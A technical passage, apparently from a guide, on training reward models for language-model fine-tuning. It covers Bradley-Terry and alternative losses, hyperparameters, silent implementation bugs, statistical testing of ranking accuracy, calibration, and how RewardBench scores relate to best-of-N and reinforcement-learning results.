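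Giving each answer a single score still has limits, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several. Human preferences can be circular. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can match all three preferences, so the model has to get at least one pair wrong. The score also doesn't depend on the alternative the annotator saw, and it combines helpfulness, safety and accuracy into one number.

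### Fixing the free constant

Let C(x) be any number that depends only on the prompt x, and add it to the score of every answer to that prompt. The difference becomes

(r(chosen) + C(x)) − (r(rejected) + C(x)) = r(chosen) − r(rejected),

so the loss and the gradient stay the same. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same probability of 0.69 as 1.2 and 0.4.

C(x) doesn't affect the ranking of answers to one prompt, but it can matter in other ways. In some ensembles, differing offsets between models make the lowest or median score meaningless. Large offsets also reduce precision. Many programs compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can only represent multiples of 0.5 between 64 and 128. It would round scores of 101.2 and 100.4 to 101.0 and 100.5, shrinking the lead from 0.8 to 0.5. Near 1, representable values are less than 0.01 apart.

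Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix the constant by adding a centring term to the loss:

L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + η · (r(chosen) + r(rejected))².

They use η = 0.01. For scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the term adds 0.01 × 1.6² = 0.026. Shifting both scores down by 0.8, to 0.4 and −0.4, makes it zero and leaves the difference alone. At 101.2 and 100.4, it would add more than 400. (The paper prints the term with a plus sign beside a likelihood to be maximised, which would push the scores away from zero. The plus sign belongs with a loss.)

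If a prompt has several answers and the team trains on all their pairs, the best constant makes the prompt's average score zero. A centred score of 0.5 therefore means "somewhat better than the average answer annotators saw for this prompt". It doesn't measure absolute quality, because four answers average zero whether they are all excellent or all terrible.

### Margins, whole rankings and ratings

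The plain loss treats every pair alike, whether the chosen answer is slightly better or far better. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) makes this its main criticism and proposes margins that adjust during training. Meta used a simpler fixed margin for Llama 2. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank with scale.

Wang and colleagues use the margin and scaled losses from the previous section to explain one way a margin can do harm. The table shows some of their cases, with m = 1 for a slight preference and m = 3 for a strong one.

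| Model's ordering | Stated preference | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, d = 1 | Slight | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Right, d = 1 | Strong | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| Wrong, d = −1 | Slight | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| Wrong, d = −1 | Strong | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |

The margin loss gives the same penalty, 2.13, to a correctly ordered pair with too small a lead and to a pair in the wrong order. Training can then go toward widening leads that are already adequate. The scaled loss penalizes the two cases differently. Wang and colleagues add that wrong labels are more common among slight preferences, which the scaled loss weights less.

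*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tests steeper weights of 1, 3 and 10, taken from an earlier reward model, INF-ORM. One strong preference then counts as much as ten slight ones, so the labels for strong preferences need to be reliable. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) also tests a hinge loss, which stops widening the preferred answer's lead once it reaches a set size, and a focal loss, which gives less weight to easy pairs. Lambert judges that none of the many modifications has become standard practice.

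When annotators rank several answers, the model can learn from the whole ranking. The Plackett-Luce loss, used for the Starling models, treats a ranking as a series of choices, each picking the best of the answers that remain. With two answers, it is the same as the Bradley-Terry loss. Using the final scores from the fusion table (2.1, 0.9, −0.6 and −1.4 for A, B, C and D), the probability that A comes first is 0.72, that B comes next is 0.76, and that D then beats C is 0.31. The annotator's ranking A, B, D, C has a probability of 0.72 × 0.76 × 0.31, or about 0.17, which gives a loss of 1.79.

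For regression, annotators rate each answer separately, say from 1 to 5, instead of comparing pairs. Training then minimises the squared difference between the model's score and the rating. This fixes the zero point and scale of the scores, but only if "4" means the same thing to every annotator and for every prompt, which comparisons don't require.

Low squared error also doesn't guarantee the right order. If the true ratings of two answers are 4.0 and 3.9 and the model predicts 3.9 and 4.0, the errors are tiny but the order is wrong. Predictions of 9 and 7 would rank the answers correctly despite much larger errors. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that squared error does limit the average error in the predicted preference probability, which is at most ¼√(2 × mean squared error). At a mean squared error of 0.08, that is ten percentage points.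 The bound assumes that the errors on the two answers are unrelated and that the true scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, which a five-point rating may not be. This result is a reason to train on both ratings and comparisons when a team has them.

### Classifying each answer separately

A still simpler method breaks up the pairs. The team labels every chosen answer 1 and every rejected answer 0, shuffles them, and trains an ordinary binary classifier to predict the label. For a pair with scores s(chosen) and s(rejected), the loss is

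−log σ(s(chosen)) − log σ(−s(rejected)).

Adding the same constant to both scores now changes the loss. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 give a loss of 1.18, and subtracting 0.8 from both, which makes them 0.4 and −0.4, lowers it to 1.03.

This method looks crude because "rejected" doesn't mean "bad". The loser between two excellent answers gets a 0, and the winner between two terrible ones gets a 1. Sun and colleagues argue that it works anyway. The classifier estimates how likely an answer is to win against a randomly chosen opponent, and a better answer to the same prompt always has a higher chance of that. With the fusion scores, and opponents drawn from the other three answers, an ideal classifier would give:

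| Answer | Bradley-Terry score | Chance of beating a random other answer | Classifier score (log-odds of that chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 89% | 2.1 |
| B | 0.9 | 65% | 0.6 |
| C | −0.6 | 31% | −0.8 |
| D | −1.4 | 14% | −1.8 |

If one set of scores is a strictly increasing function of another, the gaps between scores may differ but the order is the same. Sun and colleagues call this order consistency. Both sets rank the same answer first, so best-of-N selection returns the same answer with either, and ranking accuracy is also the same. The Bradley-Terry loss sets a harder target, because the scores must give the right preference probabilities as well as the right order.

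Ranking answers in the right order is enough for some uses of a reward model, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the scores, because the optimiser works with their average. Suppose one way of answering always scores 1, and another scores 0 half the time and 2 the other half, so both average 1. Raising the top score from 2 to 10 leaves the order of the individual answers unchanged, but the second way now averages 5.

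Sun and colleagues compared the methods in over 12,000 training runs. They varied the language model that wrote the answers (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B or Llama 3 8B, each with and without supervised fine-tuning), used Anthropic's two sets of prompts (helpful and harmless), and tested three ways of choosing which answers to pair, six levels of label noise, four dataset sizes from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, three reward models and five random seeds, for a total of 12,960 combinations. They could run this many because they didn't fine-tune any backbone for the reward models. They computed each answer's vector once with Gemma 2B and trained only small models on the vectors. All the runs took about 6,000 processor-core hours.

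The researchers trained three reward models. The first was a small neural network with the Bradley-Terry loss, the second was the same kind of network trained as a classifier, and the third was LightGBM, a classifier built from decision trees. They didn't use LightGBM with the Bradley-Terry loss because that loss requires running two answers through one differentiable network. Existing public reward models simulated the annotators. They mislabelled close pairs more often than distant ones, and the overall error rate ranged from 5% to 38%. To test a trained model, the researchers had it choose the best of 500 answers to each of about 2,300 test prompts per dataset, then checked the score that the simulated annotator's reward model gave the chosen answer.

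The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry, and their advantage grew with label noise, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The previous section estimated that a single human label is wrong about 13% to 26% of the time, so the classifiers would do better on most human-labelled datasets if these results carried over. That is a large extrapolation, because the experiment used frozen vectors and simulated annotators, and it measured best-of-500 selection instead of held-out accuracy. A team that fine-tunes the whole backbone has good reason to try the classification loss on its own data, but not yet to assume that it will do better.

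In the same study, Sun and colleagues question comparing only answers to the same prompt. Two answers from one model to one prompt are often similar in quality, and annotators are more likely to mislabel close pairs. In the study's model of an annotator, doubling the spread of quality raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 77.8%. Comparing answers across prompts widens the spread, and it improved the reward models substantially, most of all where the answers to each prompt were alike. Cross-prompt pairs would also constrain the prompts' constants relative to one another. However, the experiment used only simulated annotators, which already have a score for every answer and so can easily compare an answer about fusion with one about tax. People may find that comparison close to meaningless.

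### Learning rate, batch size and adapters

The learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, is the setting most likely to make a training run fail. The right value depends on the size of the backbone and how much of it the team trains.

For encoders such as DeBERTa, common starting points from text classification are a learning rate between 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, batches of 16 to 64 pairs, and one to three epochs (passes through the data). These are general fine-tuning conventions, so a team should try two or three learning rates on its own pairs. Eisenstein and colleagues used a higher rate, 10⁻⁴, for reward models built on T5, an older encoder-decoder transformer, in sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They raised the rate gradually over the first 500 steps for dialogue and the first 1,000 for summaries, then held it constant. Batches were 64 for dialogue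 and 32 for summaries.

Large decoders need much smaller learning rates. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model at a learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶ with 64 prompts per batch. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tried three rates on an eight-billion-parameter backbone and got the best results from the middle one, 3 × 10⁻⁶.

Library defaults can be far from these values. The reward-model trainer in TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, has a default learning rate of 10⁻⁴, according to its documentation on Mintlify. That is five times the highest rate Malik and colleagues tried, which gave their worst results. The documentation's first example uses a backbone of only 0.6 billion parameters, where a high rate may be less harmful. A lower rate is probably better for fully fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model.

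Training adapters takes less memory than full fine-tuning. LoRA, the most common kind, freezes the backbone and trains small additional matrices inside its layers, along with the scoring head. Full fine-tuning with a standard optimiser takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 128 gigabytes for eight billion parameters, not counting memory for the text being processed. A frozen backbone of that size takes 16 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, and the adapters add little. The TRL documentation recommends a learning rate of about 10⁻³ for adapters, since all the weights being trained are new. Full fine-tuning of an encoder with 300 million parameters fits on an ordinary GPU, so adapters save much less there.

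The last decision is which checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) to keep. Eisenstein and colleagues saved checkpoints during training and kept the one that did best on a validation set. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss may not have the highest validation accuracy. If a misranked validation pair goes from d = −0.8 to d = −4, its loss rises from 1.17 to 4.02, but accuracy doesn't change because the pair was already wrong. Loss can therefore rise while accuracy stays steady if the model is becoming overconfident. Accuracy is the better guide if the team only needs a ranking, and loss is better if it will use the probabilities. The final test needs different pairs because the validation pairs were used to choose the checkpoint.

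### One epoch or two

The usual advice is to train for a single epoch to avoid overfitting. Lambert describes this as the most common practice, and OpenAI found with InstructGPT that further epochs quickly made validation loss worse. Part of the reason is that, after one pass, the pairs the model still gets wrong have the largest gradients, and many of those pairs are mislabelled. A second pass gives the model another chance to memorise them.

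Malik and colleagues tested this advice while building RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which the reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would get 25%. They trained 120 Bradley-Terry models with different backbones, data, learning rates and numbers of epochs. The first experiments used two sets of pairs, a Tulu set of about 270,000 and a Skywork set of about 80,000, and gave these average scores:

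| Backbone and pairs | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu pairs | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu pairs | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu pairs | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Skywork pairs | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Tulu pairs | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

A second epoch helped at the two lower learning rates, but at the highest rate each additional epoch lowered the score. Two epochs at 10⁻⁶ scored almost the same as one epoch at 3 × 10⁻⁶, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from making up for small steps. That can't be the whole explanation, because two epochs at 3 × 10⁻⁶ beat every one-epoch run on the same backbone and pairs. The smaller differences may be chance, since two runs with identical settings elsewhere in the study scored 60.0 and 59.1.

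After this, the researchers stopped using three-epoch runs and trained for one or two epochs instead. They took the best model for each of 18 combinations of backbone and training data, and eight of these had trained for two epochs. We would expect about nine if the number of epochs made no difference and they had tried both equally often. This is good evidence that a second epoch is not generally harmful, but no evidence that it is generally better.

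Overtraining also did less harm in reinforcement learning than on the benchmark. At the highest learning rate, a reward model trained for three epochs scored 49.8 on RewardBench 2, while one trained for a single epoch scored 55.6. Assistants trained against these models scored almost the same on a set of general tests (60.2 and 60.7). The gap was larger in best-of-16 selection (48.0 and 51.5).

A reasonable plan is to train for two epochs at a low learning rate, save a checkpoint at least at the end of each, and keep the one that performs best on the validation pairs. The first epoch's checkpoint is more likely to be the best if the labels are noisy or if many overlapping pairs come from the same rankings.

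### Faults that don't stop the program

Many mistakes in this kind of code produce no error message. The loss may even fall, but the reward model is worse than it should be.

| Fault | Symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The head reads the wrong position in padded texts | Loss stays near 0.69, or an answer's score changes with the other texts in its batch | Score an answer alone, then beside a much longer one |
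| Truncation cuts off the ends of answers | Some pairs get exactly equal scores | Count the texts that exceed the length limit |
| Training and live service use different templates | Accuracy is good in the training program and lower in the service | Run the same 100 pairs through both and compare scores |
| Texts in use are much longer than in training | Accuracy falls as length increases | Measure accuracy separately for short and long answers |
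| Dropout stays on in use | The same answer gets a different score each time | Score one answer twice |
| The saved files lack the scoring head | Accuracy falls to about 50% after loading | Compare scores before saving and after loading |
| One dataset has chosen and rejected reversed | Accuracy is far below 50% on that dataset | Report accuracy by dataset |

The padding fault is easy to introduce. The example code in Lambert's textbook finds the last real token by adding up the mask and subtracting one. For a text of nine tokens with padding on the right, this correctly gives position 8 (counting from zero). If the tokenizer pads on the left to a length of 12, the real tokens are at positions 3 to 11, and position 8 holds the sixth real token. If it pads to 20, position 8 is padding. Chatbots usually need left padding to generate text in batches, so a tokenizer set up for a chatbot can cause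 this fault. When the prompt is long, the position may fall inside the prompt, and then the vector contains nothing about the answer except a trace of its length. Searching the mask for the last 1, as in the pseudocode above, works with padding on either side.

A related fault occurs when the padding token is the same as the end-of-text token, which is TRL's fallback if the tokenizer has no padding token. Code that looks for the first padding token then finds the real end-of-text token and reads the score one position too early. This may do little harm in training, because the model can learn to score from that earlier position. It becomes a problem if the live service uses different code that reads the score at the end-of-text token.

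Truncation is most harmful when the prompt is long. If the prompt alone fills the available length, the chosen and rejected texts become identical, d is exactly zero, and the pair contributes nothing to training. TRL avoids this by discarding any pair in which either text exceeds the limit, which is 1,024 tokens by default. This keeps the inputs intact, but it removes long answers from the training data and may discard a large share of the pairs, so it helps to compare the number of pairs before and after filtering.

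A pretrained decoder has no scoring head, so the library creates one with random weights. When training with adapters, the team must explicitly list this head among the parts to train and save, according to the TRL documentation. Otherwise the saved adapter won't include the head, and the next program to load the model will attach a new random one.

Dropout sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero at each training step, to discourage overfitting. Leaving it on when the trained model scores answers is always a mistake, because the noise can reverse the ranking of two answers with close scores. During training it is optional. Eisenstein and colleagues used a dropout rate of 5%, while TRL turns dropout off by default to make the scores more consistent. The case for turning it off is stronger for reward models than for most classifiers, because the loss depends on the difference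 between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Dropout normally zeroes different values for each answer, so the difference contains noise from both.

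## Measuring ranking accuracy on held-out pairs

Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that the reward model orders correctly. A pair with equal scores usually counts as half correct, because breaking the tie at random would get it right half the time. A model that orders 1,400 of 2,000 pairs correctly has an accuracy of 70%. That can be a good result on human labels, because label errors may limit even a perfect model to about 85% accuracy.

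### Sampling error

A different sample of 2,000 pairs from the same source would give a slightly different accuracy. If the pairs are independent, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000) = 0.0102,

where p is the accuracy and n the number of pairs. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about two points, so it runs from 68% to 72%. It narrows with the square root of n. With 500 pairs it is plus or minus four points, and getting down to one point takes about 8,100 pairs.

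Now suppose a second model gets 71.5% on the same 2,000 pairs. An unpaired test, which treats the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples, gives a standard error of 1.4 points for the difference. The gap of 1.5 points is then only about one standard error (z = 1.0), which could easily be chance. But this test throws away useful information, because both models took the same test:

| | First model right | First model wrong |
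|---|---|---|
| Second model right | 1,315 | 115 |
| Second model wrong | 85 | 485 |

The 1,800 pairs on which the models agree can't show which is better. If the models were equally good, the other 200 would split like coin flips, with about 100 on each side. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from that:

z = (115 − 85) / √(115 + 85) = 30 / 14.1 = 2.1.

A split this uneven happens by chance about 3% of the time, so the paired test detects the gap. The estimate of its size is not very precise, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 2.9 points. To use this test, a team has to save the result for each pair, because the two accuracies alone don't show how often the models disagree.

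### Shared prompts and repeated training runs

These formulas assume that pairs are independent, but pairs from the same prompt usually aren't. If a model badly overrates one answer in a ranking of four, it may get three of the six pairs wrong. For prompts with m pairs each, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results on the same prompt. With six pairs per prompt and ρ = 0.2, the variance doubles. The interval around 70% widens to 2.8 points, and the z of 2.1 in the paired test falls to about 1.5.

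Resampling by prompt (a cluster bootstrap) accounts for this without requiring an estimate of ρ. The program draws prompts at random with replacement until it has as many as the original test set, keeps all the pairs for each prompt drawn, and recalculates the accuracy. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. To compare two models, the program calculates the accuracy of both on each draw and records the difference.

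Even then, the interval only describes the models the team trained. Retraining with a different random seed changes the order of the pairs and the scoring head's starting weights, which changes the accuracy. Malik and colleagues list two pairs of runs with identical settings on RewardBench 2. One pair scored 60.0 and 59.1, and the other scored 72.9 and 71.9. They don't explain the differences. If the seed was the cause, a single run has a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 points, and a gap of less than two points between two methods with one run each is weak evidence that either is better. Five runs per method would reduce the standard error of the gap to about 0.4 points. I would not rely on estimates from four runs, though, so a team should measure the variation in its own setup.

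### Calibration

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while calibration concerns the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula derives from them. A calibrated model that gives 80% probabilities is right about 80% of the time. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measure the shortfall with the expected calibration error. The program sorts predictions into bins by probability, takes the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions. Here is an invented example for a model with 70% accuracy:

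| Pairs | Average probability for the answer the model prefers | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| 600 | 80% | 76% | 4 points |
| 400 | 95% | 91% | 4 points |

The calibration error is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 3 points, and the model is overconfident in every bin. Small bins exaggerate the error. With ten bins of 200 pairs each, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured error of about two points by chance.

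Multiplying all the scores by three doesn't change the accuracy, but it raises a probability of 69% to 92%. The usual fix is to divide all the scores by one constant fitted on validation pairs.

Thies and colleagues tested the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four answers. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This relationship was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for maths and precise instructions, where a small slip can make an answer completely wrong. The benchmark's labels are mostly based on checkable facts, so a model that has correctly learned how often human annotators disagree may look underconfident on it. A team that needs probabilities of human preference should therefore check calibration on human-labelled pairs.

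### Pairs from the same source and from elsewhere

Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset measures how well the model has learned that dataset's prompts, answer styles and annotators' preferences. Pairs from other sources are needed to test whether that learning carries over. Accuracy can rise on one set and barely change on the other. In Liu, Pan and colleagues' experiment with finer preference labels, it rose by four points on RewardBench but barely changed on held-out pairs from the training source.

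The drop can be severe when the new texts look very different. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on long research reports, in pairs and in groups of three or four. One older classifier with eight billion parameters scored no higher than 39% on any measure, including simple pairs, where guessing gives 50%. A result that far below chance can also come from loading the model incorrectly, which is worth ruling out first.

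If the reward model will score one assistant's answers, the most relevant test pairs are pairs of answers from that assistant. Public benchmarks can't supply these, but they let a team compare its reward model with other teams' models.

### How RewardBench works

*RewardBench*, released by the Allen Institute for AI in March 2024, was the first widely used public test of reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer, in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Many of the rejected answers contain a subtle but checkable fault, such as a bug or a wrong fact, according to the paper.

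By 2025 several models scored 95% on RewardBench, leaving little room for improvement. Some of that progress came from leaks and shortcuts. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from its training data because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *reWordBench* that every correct solution in the maths pairs put its final answer in a LaTeX box, while every wrong one put it under an "Answer" heading, so a model could get those pairs right without checking any maths.

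### How RewardBench 2 works

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder and to avoid reusing prompts from other tests. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users of chatbots. In five of the six subsets, the model has to give the one correct answer a higher score than three wrong ones:

| Subset | Prompts | How the team established which answers were right |
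|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Programs checked rules such as "answer without the letter u" |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote among model answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Written rubrics, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | Wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Manual check |

Random guessing scores 25% in this format, with one correct answer and three wrong ones, instead of 50% on pairs. This leaves a wider range of scores for separating weak models from strong ones. The task is also harder, because a model that beats each wrong answer 90% of the time would beat all three only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The real figure is usually higher because the comparisons share the correct answer's score. Malik and colleagues found that models scored about 20 points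 lower than on the first RewardBench.

The answers come from 20 language models, partly for fairness. In a separate experiment with 977 prompts, reward models slightly favoured text from their own backbone's family. When a prompt gives precise instructions, the same model writes all four answers. Otherwise, a well-written answer that broke the instructions might be compared with a poor one that followed them, and it wouldn't be clear which should rank higher.

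The ties subset contains questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." One part of the score requires every correct answer to score higher than every wrong one, and the other requires the gap between right and wrong answers to be larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose a model gives red 2.0, green 1.6, blue 1.5 and brown 0.3. The gap between blue and brown is 1.2 and the spread among the correct colors is 0.5, so the model passes both parts. If it gives red 3.0, green 1.4, blue 1.0 and brown 0.6, the order is still right, but the model fails the second part because the gap is 0.4 and the spread is 2.0. Reinforcement learning with those scores would reward the assistant more for switching from "blue" to "red" than for switching from "brown" to "blue".

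The final score is the unweighted average of the six subset scores. The precise instructions, math and ties subsets contain only 24% of the prompts but make up half of the score. For a model that averages about 84, the sampling error is roughly two points each way, and these three subsets cause about nine-tenths of the sampling variance.

### The standings in 2026

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, compared their own system with scores from the official leaderboard in May:

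| System | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues' hybrid reward | 79.5 | 71.0 | 88.1 | 92.2 | 82.7 | 97.3 | 85.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B classifier | 84.6 | 66.2 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit, 72B judge | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |

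In the hybrid system, GPT-5 writes a rubric for each prompt in advance. A 35-billion-parameter language model then marks each criterion separately and gives an overall grade, and programs check any exact requirements. The hybrid system scores one point higher than the Skywork classifier, which is within sampling error, and needs several model calls per answer, while the classifier needs one pass. The Skywork model dates from 2025 and was still the best classifier, at 84.1, in the comparison *Skill-RM* (2026) published in June. The proprietary judges in the table are also from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

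Starling-RM-34B topped the first RewardBench at launch, but *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of only 45.5 for it on RewardBench 2.

A small lead on a single subset is weak evidence that one model is better. *BiArbiter* (2026) reports that its four-billion-parameter model beats Claude Opus 4 on precise instructions by 44.38 to 41.9, or 71 prompts to 67. Even if the two models differed on only four prompts, all four would favor the same model one time in eight by chance.

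Averages are also comparable only if they use the same scoring rules. *VERA* (2026) scores ties by a simpler method, so its averages can't be compared with the official ones. Its results are also a good reason to report every subset. The paper's training method improved an eight-billion-parameter judge on five of the six subsets but cut its accuracy on the sixth, safety, from 81% to 50%.

### What accuracy predicts

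Malik and colleagues tested whether a high score on RewardBench 2 leads to better results in use. For best-of-16 selection, they generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests of maths, coding, knowledge and instruction-following. For each of 113 reward models, they then selected the answer to each prompt to which the model gave its highest score. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the selected answers was 0.87.

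That is strong evidence that the benchmark can separate good selectors from bad ones, but weaker evidence that it can separate close competitors, since the 113 models varied widely in quality. One reward model with a benchmark score of 68.7 picked answers that averaged 52.4 on the tests, while another with a score of 60.0 reached 53.6. The team also chose a fairly weak assistant to write the answers. Stronger assistants got so many of the 16 right that choosing among the answers mattered less, which made the results less informative.

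The link was much weaker in reinforcement learning. The team used 17 different reward models to train the same assistant, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Assistant after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same origin and prompts as the assistant's training | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but deliberately trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
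| Different origin (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same origin, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

A very bad reward model clearly harmed the assistant, but above a score of about 50 the gains levelled off. The three reward models with a different origin had the highest benchmark scores and the best selection results, yet they barely improved the assistant. Changing the penalty that keeps the assistant near its starting point didn't close the gap. It is surprising that the difference in origin mattered so much, because Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both started from the same pretrained model. In selection, the reward model only judges the assistant's existing answers, whereas reinforcement learning keeps changing them, which may explain why the same reward model can do well at one and badly at the other. There were only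 three such reward models, all on one backbone, so it's hard to say how general this is. Malik and colleagues advise applying a top reward model's training recipe to one's own assistant instead of downloading the finished model.

Other studies also find that accuracy is only weakly linked to results from reinforcement learning. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score didn't always produce a better assistant, and that how easily the assistant could exploit the reward model mattered more. For generative judges, *R-Align* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.37 between accuracy on one preference test and later results. However, the judges' accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, which makes a high correlation hard to get. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that scores on its benchmark of individual users' preferences had rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N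 results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning results. Those coefficients are what one would expect from a ranking of just six models, so they are very uncertain.

### Why the spread of scores matters

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for the weak link. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average for that prompt. Suppose an assistant gives two answers equally often. If their scores are 1 and 0, the better one is 0.5 above average. If the scores are 1 and 0.9, it is only 0.05 above average, and the first training step is a tenth as large. Ranking accuracy is the same in both cases because the answers are in the same order.

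The relevant quantity is the variance of the scores over the answers the assistant is likely to give. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to this variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't count as an improvement, so they put the reward models on a common scale before comparing them. They also prove that the best reward model can depend on the assistant, because a model may give widely different scores to one assistant's likely answers and nearly equal scores to another's.

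To test this, they used an existing reward model as the "true" reward and had it relabel the training pairs. They trained five reward models with different shares of pairs written by the assistant itself, a 2.8-billion-parameter model. They made a sixth by squeezing the true scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows four of the six:

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the assistant's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
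|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the assistant | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the assistant | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the assistant | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model improved the assistant much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. Accuracy alone correlated negatively, but largely because one of the six models was designed to be accurate and to improve the assistant slowly, so the result doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. Inaccurate reward models stopped helping sooner in longer runs. In a second experiment, the public reward model with the largest variance gave little true improvement because it was inaccurate.

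None of this affects best-of-N selection, which uses only the order of the scores. For reinforcement learning, a team can sample several answers per prompt from its own assistant, then check how accurately the reward model ranks them and how widely its scores vary.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights each ranking error by how much it would harm training. This weighted accuracy usually predicted the final assistant's performance better than plain accuracy did, but sometimes still predicted it poorly.

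### Rewritten inputs

A reward model should keep its ranking when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues tested this by altering RewardBench in 28 ways, including paraphrasing texts, adding typos, putting quotation marks around the prompt and answers, and renaming variables in code. Some changes were adversarial, such as adding the comment "bad" after each line of correct code.

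Seven leading classifiers and three generative judges all lost accuracy when the test pairs were changed, in many cases falling below chance. Swapping the answer formats in the maths pairs cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so it had been relying partly on the LaTeX box. The classifier with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. A lead on the original test is therefore a weak reason to prefer one top model to another.

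The researchers also found a partial remedy. They paraphrased each training answer and added a term to the loss that penalises the squared difference between the original's score and the paraphrase's:

| Category | Standard model: original → altered | With the extra term: original → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
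| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The new model scored lower on the original RewardBench test in every category, but higher on the altered texts in every category except safety. When each model picked the best of 64 answers or chose training examples for an assistant, a language-model judge preferred the new model's results, in up to 59% of cases. Someone who looked only at the RewardBench score would have rejected the new model.

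### Batch size and padding

A reward model's accuracy on the same pairs can also change with the batch size. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a user who ran one released model with batch sizes of 1, 2 and 3 and got 42.9%, 47.6% and 48.0%. Using the wrong chat template had made the problem worse. With the right template and some fixes, the results for that model stayed between 45.2% and 46.1%. A much stronger model still went from 76.4% at a batch size of 1 to 77.6% at 20, a difference of 11 pairs out of 985.

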